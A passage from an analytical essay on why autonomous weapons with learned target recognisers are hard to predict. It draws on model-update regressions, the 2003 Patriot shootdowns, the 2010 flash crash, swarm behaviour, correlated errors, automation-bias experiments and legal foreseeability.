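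The problem can be worse when an update adds new categories, as when an army wants its munition to recognise a newly captured type of vehicle. In an experiment in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), adding categories to an ImageNet recogniser caused negative flips on 9.15 per cent of the pictures from the old categories. The version of their method with the fewest flips reduced this to 6.02 per cent, but raised the error rate across all categories from 32.9 to 34.1 per cent. Developers may have to choose between preserving old behaviour and learning new targets well.

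It is also hard to predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to language models that raised average accuracy. On one set of programming problems, each of five updates broke between 17 and 40 answers that the old model had got right. Some warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer, helped predict such failures for some tasks and updates, but none did so for all. Language models are very different from target recognisers, so this is weak evidence about weapons, but it suggests that testers should run both versions on the same cases and not rely on the new version's confidence.

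A new version may outperform the old one because of a lucky training run, and its maker may wrongly credit the new design. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that a comparison of two single models should allow for the variation that random seeds alone would cause.

### Frozen, replaced or still learning

Operators can learn how a frozen version of the network behaves. They may discover that it mistakes buses with luggage on the roof for tanks, and it will keep doing so until somebody replaces it. This knowledge helps only if every munition in the store has the same version. Each strike uses up a munition, and a later batch of replacements may carry a different network under the same product name.

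When a maker replaces a version between missions, engineers can compare the old and new versions before the new one flies by running both on recorded pictures from earlier flights and examining every vehicle for which the answer changed. This takes fairly little effort and would catch the false match in the depot, provided the recordings include the depot. Engineers can't learn from it what the new version will do with vehicles that aren't in the recordings.

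Frequent updates also leave less time to learn how each version behaves, at most a month if the maker retrains monthly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a weapon for one setting can make it worse in others, even ones its original training covered. For example, a munition tuned all winter for one front may get better each month at recognising tanks there, but do worse when the army moves it south.

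The 2023 revision of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to be tested and evaluated again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, to show that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. Kapusta and colleagues recommend periodic retesting, monitoring in use and careful control over which configuration is in service. They want a system's approval to depend on this work continuing.

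Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews also covers weapons modified after they have passed. A retrained recogniser can misidentify objects that the previous version identified correctly. These errors, called negative flips, are a good reason to treat the weapon as modified, at least until testers have compared the versions, even though a government could argue that it hasn't really changed because the recogniser still does the same job.

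A weapon that keeps learning during use is harder to test because it has no settled version. Suppose a reusable armed drone learns from its own confident matches as if they were all correct. It gives a civilian lorry a score of 0.83, counts it as a tank and adjusts its parameters to fit. The next similar lorry scores 0.86, and each one reinforces the mistake. Another drone of the same type that never encounters such a lorry doesn't develop the fault, so the army could no longer learn much about one drone by testing the other.

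Learning in flight would also make mistakes harder to investigate. Engineers could reproduce the mistaken strike on the bus because they had their own copy of the frozen network. If the network had been learning in flight, their copy would have been out of date, and the explosion would have destroyed the version that selected the bus unless the munition had transmitted its parameters first.

Some kinds of learning during use are less troublesome. An autopilot that estimates the wind and corrects for it adjusts one or two numbers. Its engineers know what those numbers mean and what range is plausible, so they can cap the correction. An army could also let its drones collect data in flight but retrain them only at the base, which would replace continuous learning with a series of versions that testers can compare.

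### Changing a line of code

Engineers who change hand-written software can see exactly what they have changed. Suppose a recogniser's rule says that a tank must be longer than six metres, and they raise the limit to seven. Comparing the two versions highlights that line. A reader can work out that the change affects only vehicles between six and seven metres long, as long as nothing else in the program uses the same number. If the engineers had retrained a network instead, the comparison could show only millions of altered parameters.

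The effects of a visible change can still surprise people. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the mathematician Robert Skeel explained that an earlier update had contributed to the Patriot battery's clock failure at Dhahran. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the system deal with fast ballistic missiles, but they did not insert it everywhere it was needed. Before the update, the software subtracted one slightly wrong time from another, and the errors largely cancelled out. Afterwards, it sometimes subtracted a wrong time from a more accurate one, and the error remained. Because the new lines were correct and the fault lay in unchanged ones, a reviewer who read only the altered code would have missed it. A reviewer could have found it by checking every use of the clock in the program.

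## Unplanned effects when weapons interact with other systems

The Patriot's clock failed at Dhahran because new code was incompatible with old code in the same program. Separate systems can also be incompatible, even when each works as its designers intended, and someone who knew all of them well could still fail to foresee what they would do together. An emergent effect is a result of this kind, which nobody designed and none of the systems produces alone.

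### Perrow's two conditions

The best-known theory of such accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts with no obvious connection affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and often can't see. Tight coupling means that the parts have no slack between them, so a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.

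*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, illustrates both conditions with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown it was closed. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck, and its indicator light failed. The trouble developed within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

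People have a better chance when only one of the two conditions is present. If a system is complicated but slow, its operators have time to work out what is wrong. If it is fast but simple, like a row of falling dominoes, they know the order in which things will happen.

In *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to meet both conditions, or to be part of larger systems that do. Operators may give a submarine or stealthy aircraft a lot of freedom because they can't stay in contact with it, so a harmful interaction could continue without their seeing it. UNIDIR also warns that backup systems can cause accidents, because they add parts that may interact with the others and because people tend to take more risks when they think something will catch their mistakes.

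Testers can't examine every interaction because there are too many combinations. An army with a total of 30 kinds of weapon, radar and jammer has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs to test, and 4,060 groups of three. The enemy's systems add more combinations, and the army can't get those systems for a trial.

Scharre adds that the danger depends on how much damage a weapon can do between the start of a failure and its correction. He compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both weapons mistake civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a civilian radar. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake before its operators noticed.

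### A Tornado over Kuwait

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how it happened. The Patriot's computer identified missiles by criteria that people had programmed, and no machine learning was involved.

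The battery was watching for ballistic missiles, but its crew could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The programmed criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the criteria, and a symbol on the crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them.

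The battery then sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also carried simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may be part of the reason. Without it, the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

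The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and according to FlightGlobal they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired on the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. US Central Command found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Most of these faults were minor on their own. Broad criteria do no harm while aircraft answer the IFF signal, and an aircraft with a silent transponder is safe if the battery's crew knows its route. Together the faults killed two people, and no one had enough time to discover how they combined.

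### A Hornet near Karbala

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the next accident involved a safeguard that commanders had added because of the first. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s. After the loss of the Tornado, units left their Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

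On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher would fire at once. He either didn't know this or had forgotten it. The interceptor flew towards the false track and switched on its own seeker to look for the missile. The seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet instead, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

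The standby rule added a human decision, as intended, but it also meant that the ordinary order "ready" now amounted to "fire". This fits UNIDIR's warning about backups.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, in which a battery mistook the Hornet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre. The centre made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. Each site's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

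The accounts differ on whether the radars were tracking an aircraft or nothing. Central Command's summary was official but did not explain how operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. Hawley's explanation is more complete, but he wrote it 14 years later. The US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. In both accounts, the mistake arose from interactions among several systems and the people connecting them, and examining any one component would not have revealed it.

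In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that had locked its radar onto his aircraft. He destroyed the radar, but nobody died.

### Foreseeing the kind of accident but not the accident

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that Perrow's theory makes such accidents seem more mysterious than they are. He thinks the theory focuses on what armed forces do with software in the field and neglects earlier choices by procurement officials and contractors who hear too little from soldiers. The Dhahran accident, he says, was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, because specialists understood the fault and had written a correction. He counts the 2003 shootdowns as further support for his own theory.

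There is good evidence that people expected trouble. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. When he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, one of the lead technical investigators told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

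However, Hawley can't have predicted a standby rule that commanders invented 11 years after his paper. He foresaw the kind of accident that would happen, which is enough to justify better training and working transponders. To predict the accident itself, he would have had to know which harmless-looking faults would coincide and on which night.

The number of opportunities also matters. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot batteries, so the Board reckoned that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Suppose there were 2 million, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one shootdown would be

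1 − 0.999999^2,000,000 ≈ 0.86.

Scharre notes that two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. That record looks terrible as a share of firings but very good as a share of the opportunities for such an error. A commander needs both figures to know how often a firing is a mistake and how rare the error is overall.

More slack would have helped, but it can also weaken the defense against missiles. After the Hornet was lost, the Air Force required the batteries to get its approval before firing. Hawley says there is often no time to get approval against a ballistic missile, so the decision in effect removed the Patriot from the fight. In 2003 this did no harm, because no more ballistic missiles came. The Board thought the largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but it suited this war poorly, because there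 were about 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile engaged.

### Programs that speeded each other up

In the Patriot accidents, people still had about a minute to act. The usual model for faster reactions between machines on opposing sides is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes.

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares. It traced the crash to a large sale of E-Minis, contracts for betting on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that a trader wanted to sell 75,000 of them and used a program that placed orders at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

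High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts. When other buyers became scarce, they began rapidly passing the same contracts among themselves, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' staff as calling a "hot-potato" effect. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by increasing its orders, according to CNNMoney (2010). The volume was misleading because it didn't mean that more people wanted to keep the contracts.

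Prices fell by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 in the afternoon, and about a minute and a half later the total fall had passed 5 per cent. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how other traders, who make money from price differences between markets, bought the cheap contracts and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

A simplified model shows how two harmless rules can combine. Suppose other traders would exchange B contracts a minute anyway, and each contract that the program sells changes hands k times in that minute. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

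B + 0.09kV.

The volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09k) as long as 0.09k is less than 1. If B is 10,000 and k is 5, it settles at about 18,200 contracts a minute, of which the program sells about 1,600. If k is 10, it settles at 100,000 and the program sells 9,000, so doubling the resales increases the program's selling more than fivefold. If k is above about 11, the volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell or somebody stops the market.

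The program's owner knew its rule exactly but could not know k, which depended on other firms' programs. Testing the selling program alone would not have revealed k either.

This loop was probably only part of the cause. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the futures commission, blamed no single factor and pointed out that European economic news had unsettled the markets all day. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with using trading programs to manipulate the market. Scharre concludes from several analyses that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

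Weapons could in principle form a similar loop, sometimes called a "flash war". Suppose two armies fly armed drones along a border. One army's drones switch on a targeting radar when an unknown aircraft comes within 5 kilometres. The other army's drones fire at any targeting radar pointed at them. Each army would regard its own rule as defensive. Then a crosswind carries two opposing drones within 5 kilometres of each other. The first army's drone switches on its radar, and the other drone fires a missile at it. If the first army also has launchers that automatically return fire, several more strikes could follow before an officer on either side reads the first alert.

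### Where the market comparison fails

After the crash, stock market regulators pursued "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too quickly. Scharre reports that more than 1,000 were triggered across several exchanges on one day in August 2015. A war has no regulator who can stop both sides. Each army can build similar halts into its own weapons, but it may lose those weapons if they stop firing while the enemy's continue.

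The comparison overstates how quickly weapons can interact and how many times they can strike. Traders can resell the same contract hundreds of times in a minute, but the example munition explodes only once and may need minutes to reach its target. Whether a chain of strikes dies out depends on how many further strikes each one provokes on average. If that number is 0.8, a chain averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 strikes. If it is 1.2, the chain may keep growing until one side runs short of weapons or somebody intervenes. An army can lower the number of strikes each one provokes by giving its weapons fewer warheads or by requiring a person to approve any return fire.

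Regulators spent months after the crash working through trading data from all sides, but after an exchange of fire at the border, each army would have only its own half of the record and might reasonably suspect that the other had attacked on purpose. The armies could keep fighting because of this suspicion long after the machines had stopped, whereas a fall in share prices can reverse within the day.

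The market does resemble war in that competitors hide their programs and try to exploit each other's. Scharre points out that an opponent who can predict a machine's reaction can provoke it deliberately. An enemy who had worked out the 5-kilometre rule could send a cheap decoy across the border to make the radars switch on.

### Ten munitions in a ring

Interactions can also surprise people when all the machines belong to one side and run the same software. In a swarm, many machines coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, without a central controller. UNIDIR mentions small vessels that swarm to protect warships from suicide attacks.

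Suppose ten copies of the example munition fly as a swarm with two rules. A munition follows any other munition close ahead of it at a distance of 200 metres, and if there is none, it searches for targets. On a straight course, the first munition searches and the other nine follow, forming a line 1.8 kilometres long. When the leader turns back at the edge of the search area, the last munition in the line is close ahead of it. The leader starts following that munition, so all ten are now following another one and none is searching.

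The munitions fly in a ring about 640 metres across until they run out of power, and then all ten warheads come down in the same small area. Neither rule specifies a ring. A single munition could never form one, and a test with three might not reveal the problem either, because a line 400 metres long would probably have passed before the leader turned around.

The ring can form without machine learning. Engineers could discover it in a simulation, find the cause by reading the two rules, and fix it by making one munition always search. If the munitions had learned how to react to their neighbours, the swarm could form the same ring, but the engineers would have no written rules to read. They could retrain the munitions with a penalty for circling, then run more simulations to check whether another pattern had replaced the ring.

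### Habits learned from partners and opponents

When several controllers learn together, each adapts to the others' behaviour. Suppose two drones must fly through a gap from opposite ends. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and collide otherwise. The designers reward only safe passes. One training run may produce a pair that always keeps right, and another a pair that always keeps left. Both pairs get perfect scores in tests.

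If an army mixes drones from the two runs, a pair with different habits will collide every time. Testers could not predict this from the earlier scores, because each drone was tested only with partners that had learned the same habit. If there are five such habits, each equally likely to go either way, the probability that two separately trained drones agree on all five is (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent. Teams that write rules by hand can also choose different sides, but one team can read the other's rule before the drones fly.

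An update could cause the same problem. If an army retrains half of its drones, the retrained drones may work well with each other but badly with the old ones. Testing each version separately on recorded flights could miss this, so testers would have to fly mixed groups.

Training against an opponent can also make a weapon's tactics hard to predict. Suppose a drone can attack high, low or from the side, and that high beats low, low beats side, and side beats high. If two controllers train against each other, each switching to whatever beats the other's latest tactic, they could cycle through the three tactics indefinitely. The finished weapon's tactic would then depend on when the developers stopped training. Even if it beat its last training partner every time, it might lose every time to an enemy that used a different tactic.

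Developers can reduce this weakness by training the controller against many opponents, including older versions of itself, or by teaching it to vary its tactics. Helsing's Centaur trained against itself, but that alone doesn't show it has this weakness. These games are much simpler than real flying, and they show how the problem can arise, not how common it is in weapons. They also show that even a perfect record with familiar partners or opponents can be a poor predictor of performance with unfamiliar ones.

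### When every copy makes the same mistake

A fleet can also fail together without any contact between its members. Suppose a certain scene has a 1 per cent chance of fooling a recogniser. If ten recognisers make independent mistakes, the chance that the scene fools all of them is

0.01^10 = 10^−20.

If ten systems each fail 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten will practically never fail together. But if the ten are identical copies of a frozen network and receive the same view, they all give the same answer, so the chance that all ten fail is 1 per cent. Even if only one error in a hundred is common to all ten, the chance that all fail is still about 1 in 10,000.

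The average number of failures is 0.1 in both of the first two cases. Identical copies are less likely to produce any failure (1 per cent, against about 10 per cent for independent ones), but if one copy fails, all of them fail.

This matters if designers use one munition to check another. Suppose the example munition is allowed to strike only if a second munition also recognises the vehicle as a tank. The false-match rate would fall from 0.5 per cent to 0.0025 per cent if the two munitions made mistakes independently, but it would not fall if they had identical networks and the same view.

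Separately trained networks are in between. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, two copies of an image network were each wrong on 21.7 per cent of pictures, and exactly one was wrong on 10.4 per cent. Both were therefore wrong on 21.7 − 10.4/2 = 16.5 per cent. When a given copy was wrong, the other was also wrong about 76 per cent of the time. The table applies this 76 per cent to the munitions.

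| The second munition's network | False-match rate when both must agree | Chance that at least one of 200 civilian vehicles would match |
|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| Trained separately, shares 76% of mistakes | 0.38% | 53% |
| Identical copy with the same view | 0.5% | 63% |

The 76 per cent figure comes from everyday photographs and could be quite different for tanks. Still, it suggests that a second training run provides much less protection than one would expect from a second opinion. A different kind of sensor, or a view from another direction, would probably help more.

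Copies of hand-written software also share their faults. Scharre says this of software in general and contrasts it with people, arguing that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at once. That seems right when soldiers judge separately, but less so when they depend on the same equipment. In Central Command's account of the Hornet, operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake within seconds, and each took the others' reports as confirmation.

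Shared errors can occur without machine learning, but learning makes them harder to find and remove because engineers can't check a network for a suspected fault by reading its code. An enemy who discovers a camouflage pattern that fools one munition can use it against all the others that carry the same network.

An army can protect itself by mixing networks, but this raises the chance that at least one munition errs. It can also launch one munition first and check what it hits before sending the other nine. That restores some of the slack needed under Perrow's theory, but it warns the enemy that more may be coming.

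## Predictable to whom: designers, testers, operators, commanders and adversaries

Sending one munition ahead of the other nine teaches its owners something about the whole fleet, but an enemy who is watching can learn the same thing. How predictable a weapon is depends on who is doing the predicting. For an outcome O and a person with information I, the relevant quantity is

P(O | I),

the probability of the outcome given what that person knows. An outcome is predictable to someone whose information justifies a probability close to 0 or 1, and it may be close to a toss-up for everybody else.

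Take a single launch of the example munition. The table gives four people's estimates of the chance that it will strike a civilian vehicle.

| Who is estimating | What this person believes | Chance of a civilian strike |
|---|---|---|
| The commander | 4 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles; false-match rate of 0.5% | 19% |
| An enemy officer with a stolen handbook | The same false-match rate, but he moved the tanks away an hour ago | 63% |
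| A tester back home | The tanks are there, but new trials put the false-match rate on such ground at 3% | 60% |
| Someone who knows both facts | No tanks; false-match rate of 3% | 99.8% |

The commander has made no mistake in his arithmetic. He lacks two facts, and two other people have one each.

A weapon's predictability depends partly on who is predicting it and partly on its design, which determines how much a person has to learn and whether anyone can learn it in time. The rule for a pressure plate fits into one sentence that a recruit can remember for life, but nobody can write such a sentence for a neural network.

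People without the rule have to rely on what they have seen. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020), an essay on the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville, describes the result as an account of what has worked in the past. That account may not hold for another observer, or keep holding for the same one.

### Five groups, five kinds of knowledge

The table shows what each group would usually know about a weapon with a learned recogniser. Real organisations divide the work differently, and one person may belong to two groups.

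| Group | Usually knows | Must predict | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | The training data, the parameters and the goal they set | How the system will behave across all its intended uses | Months or years before use |
| Testers | Results of trials, broken down by condition | Whether those results will hold elsewhere | Months before use, and again after each update |
| Commanders | The mission, the ground, reports on civilians and enemy forces, and a summary of the test results | Whether this attack will hit the right things, and how much other harm it will do | Hours or minutes before launch |
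| Operators | The display, their training and earlier flights | What the weapon will do next, and whether to stop it | Minutes or seconds |
| Adversaries | Where their own forces are, and whatever they have observed or captured | How the weapon will react to decoys, camouflage or an ambush | Anything from seconds to months |

Commanders depend on every other group, including the enemy. They also bear much of the responsibility for an attack. PAX thinks their task is getting harder because more complex target recognition, more mobile weapons and swarms make it more difficult for users to understand what might trigger a strike.

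### The lorries that the handbook left out

Even in a well-run army, some of what testers learn does not reach the launch site. Suppose the testers flew the example munition past 10,000 civilian vehicles, of which 1,000 were loaded lorries. It mistook 41 of the lorries for tanks, but only 9 of the other 9,000 vehicles. That makes 50 errors in 10,000, so the handbook gives a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent.

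A commander now launches the munition over a supply road where half of the 200 civilian vehicles are loaded lorries. Going by the handbook, he expects one of the 200 to match, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The testers' full results would have told him to expect about four, and a chance of at least one of

1 − 0.959^100 × 0.999^100 ≈ 0.99.

The testers knew about the lorries and the commander knew about the road, but neither knew both. A longer handbook would have helped, but only because the testers happened to sort their results by load. When a recogniser follows a written rule based on heat and length, testers can see from the rule which vehicles to report separately. With a network, they have to guess which categories matter, and they could easily have sorted the results by colour instead of load.

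Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, call the remedy "feed-forward". People who find a weakness during development tell the users about it, preferably as a simple condition such as "do not use over roads with heavy goods traffic". Kwik and Van Engers count the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a failure to do this, since too little attention to weaknesses during design left the crews unaware of them. A commander cannot make up for the omission later, because he would need an expert beside him to audit the algorithm. Kwik and Van Engers think it unrealistic to expect a full analysis, or any useful change to the software, once lives are at stake.

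These gaps matter in practice because the law of armed conflict judges an attack largely by what the attacker could foresee. It forbids attacks that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Kwik and Van Engers explain that the law does not penalise people who acted reasonably and in good faith but turned out to be wrong, though it requires them to consider all the information they should have taken into account. So the commander on the supply road may well be blameless, while the people who reduced the test results to one number bear more responsibility.

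A standard based on foresight can inadvertently protect people who don't know what their system will do. Kwik and Van Engers cite an American case against a trader named Coscia, whose program placed false orders to move prices. The court found that he intended this, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program with that function. Convicting him would have been much harder if he had asked only for profit and the program had learned to place false orders by itself. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using fully opaque AI in weapons could violate the law. Other lawyers regard the matter as open. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) lists ten questions, the first of which is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

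### What it takes to understand a weapon

For Holland Michel, an AI system should be understandable as well as predictable, meaning that it should do what people expect, for reasons they can follow. Whether they can follow its reasons depends partly on their workload, experience, interface and trust in the system. An operator might understand everything one munition does when watching it on a clear screen, but understand none of twelve munitions during a mortar attack, even though the software is the same.

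*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an invented air traffic control system whose software recommends a landing order that a busy controller cannot make sense of in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations, or may start accepting them without understanding them. Because the same fault can produce these opposite reactions, a designer who knows exactly how the software fails still doesn't know how the controller and the software will fail together. The analysis is conceptual and was not tested on controllers.

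In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast by Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) ask that users be able to explain, before launch, which external conditions will make the weapon apply force, though they don't ask users to read code. Someone who uses a learned target profile may be able to say only that the weapon attacks things that look like tanks, in some sense that nobody can specify. Article 36 would see this as a reason to prohibit such a weapon.

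Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in 2024 that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults. He thinks soldiers need a well-practised team of people and machines in which they can reliably predict what the machine will do, with or without a full explanation. Similarly, a dog handler can't say what her dog smells, but after years of working with it she can predict how it will behave.

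Wood's approach suits a reusable machine with frozen software that works in familiar places. It is a poor fit for the example munition, which destroys itself on each successful flight. An update can also undo what the munition's crew has learned, and the crew may have to launch it over ground where nobody has practised. Article 36's test is better for that case, and a neural network can go some way towards meeting it. A user who had seen the testers' full results could say that the munition attacks most tanks, about 4 per cent of loaded lorries and very few other vehicles. This describes what triggers a strike, but not why, and only for the conditions that somebody tested.

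### How people use a machine's advice

The most relevant experiments measure how people respond to a machine's advice, which is slightly different from how well they predict its behavior. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its output despite evidence that it is reliable. Either can lead to deaths. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

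*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

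People who knew a little about AI followed the algorithm most. The estimated chance of switching after its advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those at the top of the scale. The last figure is the least certain because few people were near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

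People switched only 1.7 percentage points more often when the advising algorithm was described as "extensively tested" than when it was described as still in testing, whereas making the picture harder to read raised switching by 3.5 points. If armies tell operators about test results in phrases like these, the phrases probably won't influence behaviour much.

Switching does not necessarily show bias, however. The shares of rounds in each condition suggest that right and wrong advice were equally common, so the adviser was apparently no more accurate than chance. But participants had little except its description to judge it by, so someone who believed the claim of "extensive testing" and switched was arguably being reasonable.

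The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. The paper gives two pairs of switching rates: 14 per cent for cadets against 23 for the public, and 6.5 against 11.6. In both pairs the cadets switched roughly 0.6 times as often. They also responded clearly to how well tested the adviser was said to be, while the young civilians hardly did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that their training may be the reason.

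There is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and the civilians 52 per cent, which on a two-way choice is barely better than guessing. Suppose both groups believe that an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to their own. When the adviser contradicts a civilian, the chance that the adviser is the one who is right is

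0.8 × 0.48 / (0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.52) ≈ 0.79.

For a cadet, the same calculation gives 0.54. The civilian should clearly switch and the cadet could reasonably go either way, even though they trust the adviser equally. The cadets' lower switching rate is therefore weak evidence that they judge machines better, and their sensitivity to the adviser's testing is better evidence. The researchers also surveyed the two groups three years apart, and language models became widely known in between.

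People can become worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a recogniser makes 10 errors in 100 cases and its supervisor catches half of them, so 5 get through. A new version makes only 1 error in 100, but the supervisor now rarely checks and catches one error in ten, so on average 0.9 errors per 100 cases get through. That is far fewer than before, but nearly twice the 0.5 the army would forecast if it assumed the supervisor would still catch half.

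None of the participants in these experiments were operating an autonomous weapon. After launch, the munition acts without anyone's approval, and its operator can only let it continue or try to stop it. The experiments are most relevant to weapons with a human supervisor, and less relevant to commanders who must decide whether to believe a handbook.

### Hiding the next move from the enemy

An army wants its own people, but not the enemy, to be able to predict its weapons. These aims conflict if everyone has the same information. One way to reconcile them is to choose between tactics at random.

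Suppose the example munition can approach its search area from the north or the south. The enemy has one anti-aircraft gun, which can cover either side. It shoots down 80 per cent of the munitions that come past it and 10 per cent of those that take the other route. If the munition always comes from the north, the enemy will notice and put the gun there. If the munition's software in effect tosses a coin before each flight, the share lost is

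0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45,

wherever the enemy puts the gun. The enemy may even know about the coin, since that doesn't help him to place the gun.

The commander doesn't know the next route either, but he knows it will be one of two, and he has checked both for houses. He also knows that he will lose about 45 munitions in 100 flights. If the coin tosses and the gun's hits are independent, the number lost will be between 35 and 55 about 95 per cent of the time. That is useful for planning, even though he can't predict what will happen on any single flight.

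If the munition's owner holds the seed of its random-number generator, he can work out every random choice in advance. The munition would then be fully predictable to him but still unpredictable to the enemy, as long as the seed stayed secret. Investigators could also use the seed to reconstruct a flight afterwards.

Kwik and Van Engers warn that randomising a weapon's behaviour to stop an enemy from gaming it adds another dimension of unpredictability. Whether this does harm depends on what the designers randomise. Choosing randomly between two approach routes with no people on them endangers nobody new. If the designers randomised the recognition threshold, the weapon might ignore a lorry with a score of 0.78 one day and attack it the next. A sensible restriction is to randomise only among actions that the commander would accept individually.

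That restriction increases losses. If the munition could also approach over a village, it would have three routes to choose from, and the share lost would fall to 33 per cent. A commander who rules out the village therefore loses about 12 more munitions per 100 flights.

A learned policy that surprises people is no substitute for a randomised tactic, because the commander knows the probabilities behind the tactic, while possibly nobody knows those behind the policy. A policy that is no longer being updated may also follow strong patterns that its owners have never noticed. An enemy who encounters it often enough can learn those patterns before its owners do.

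### The amateur's way to beat a champion

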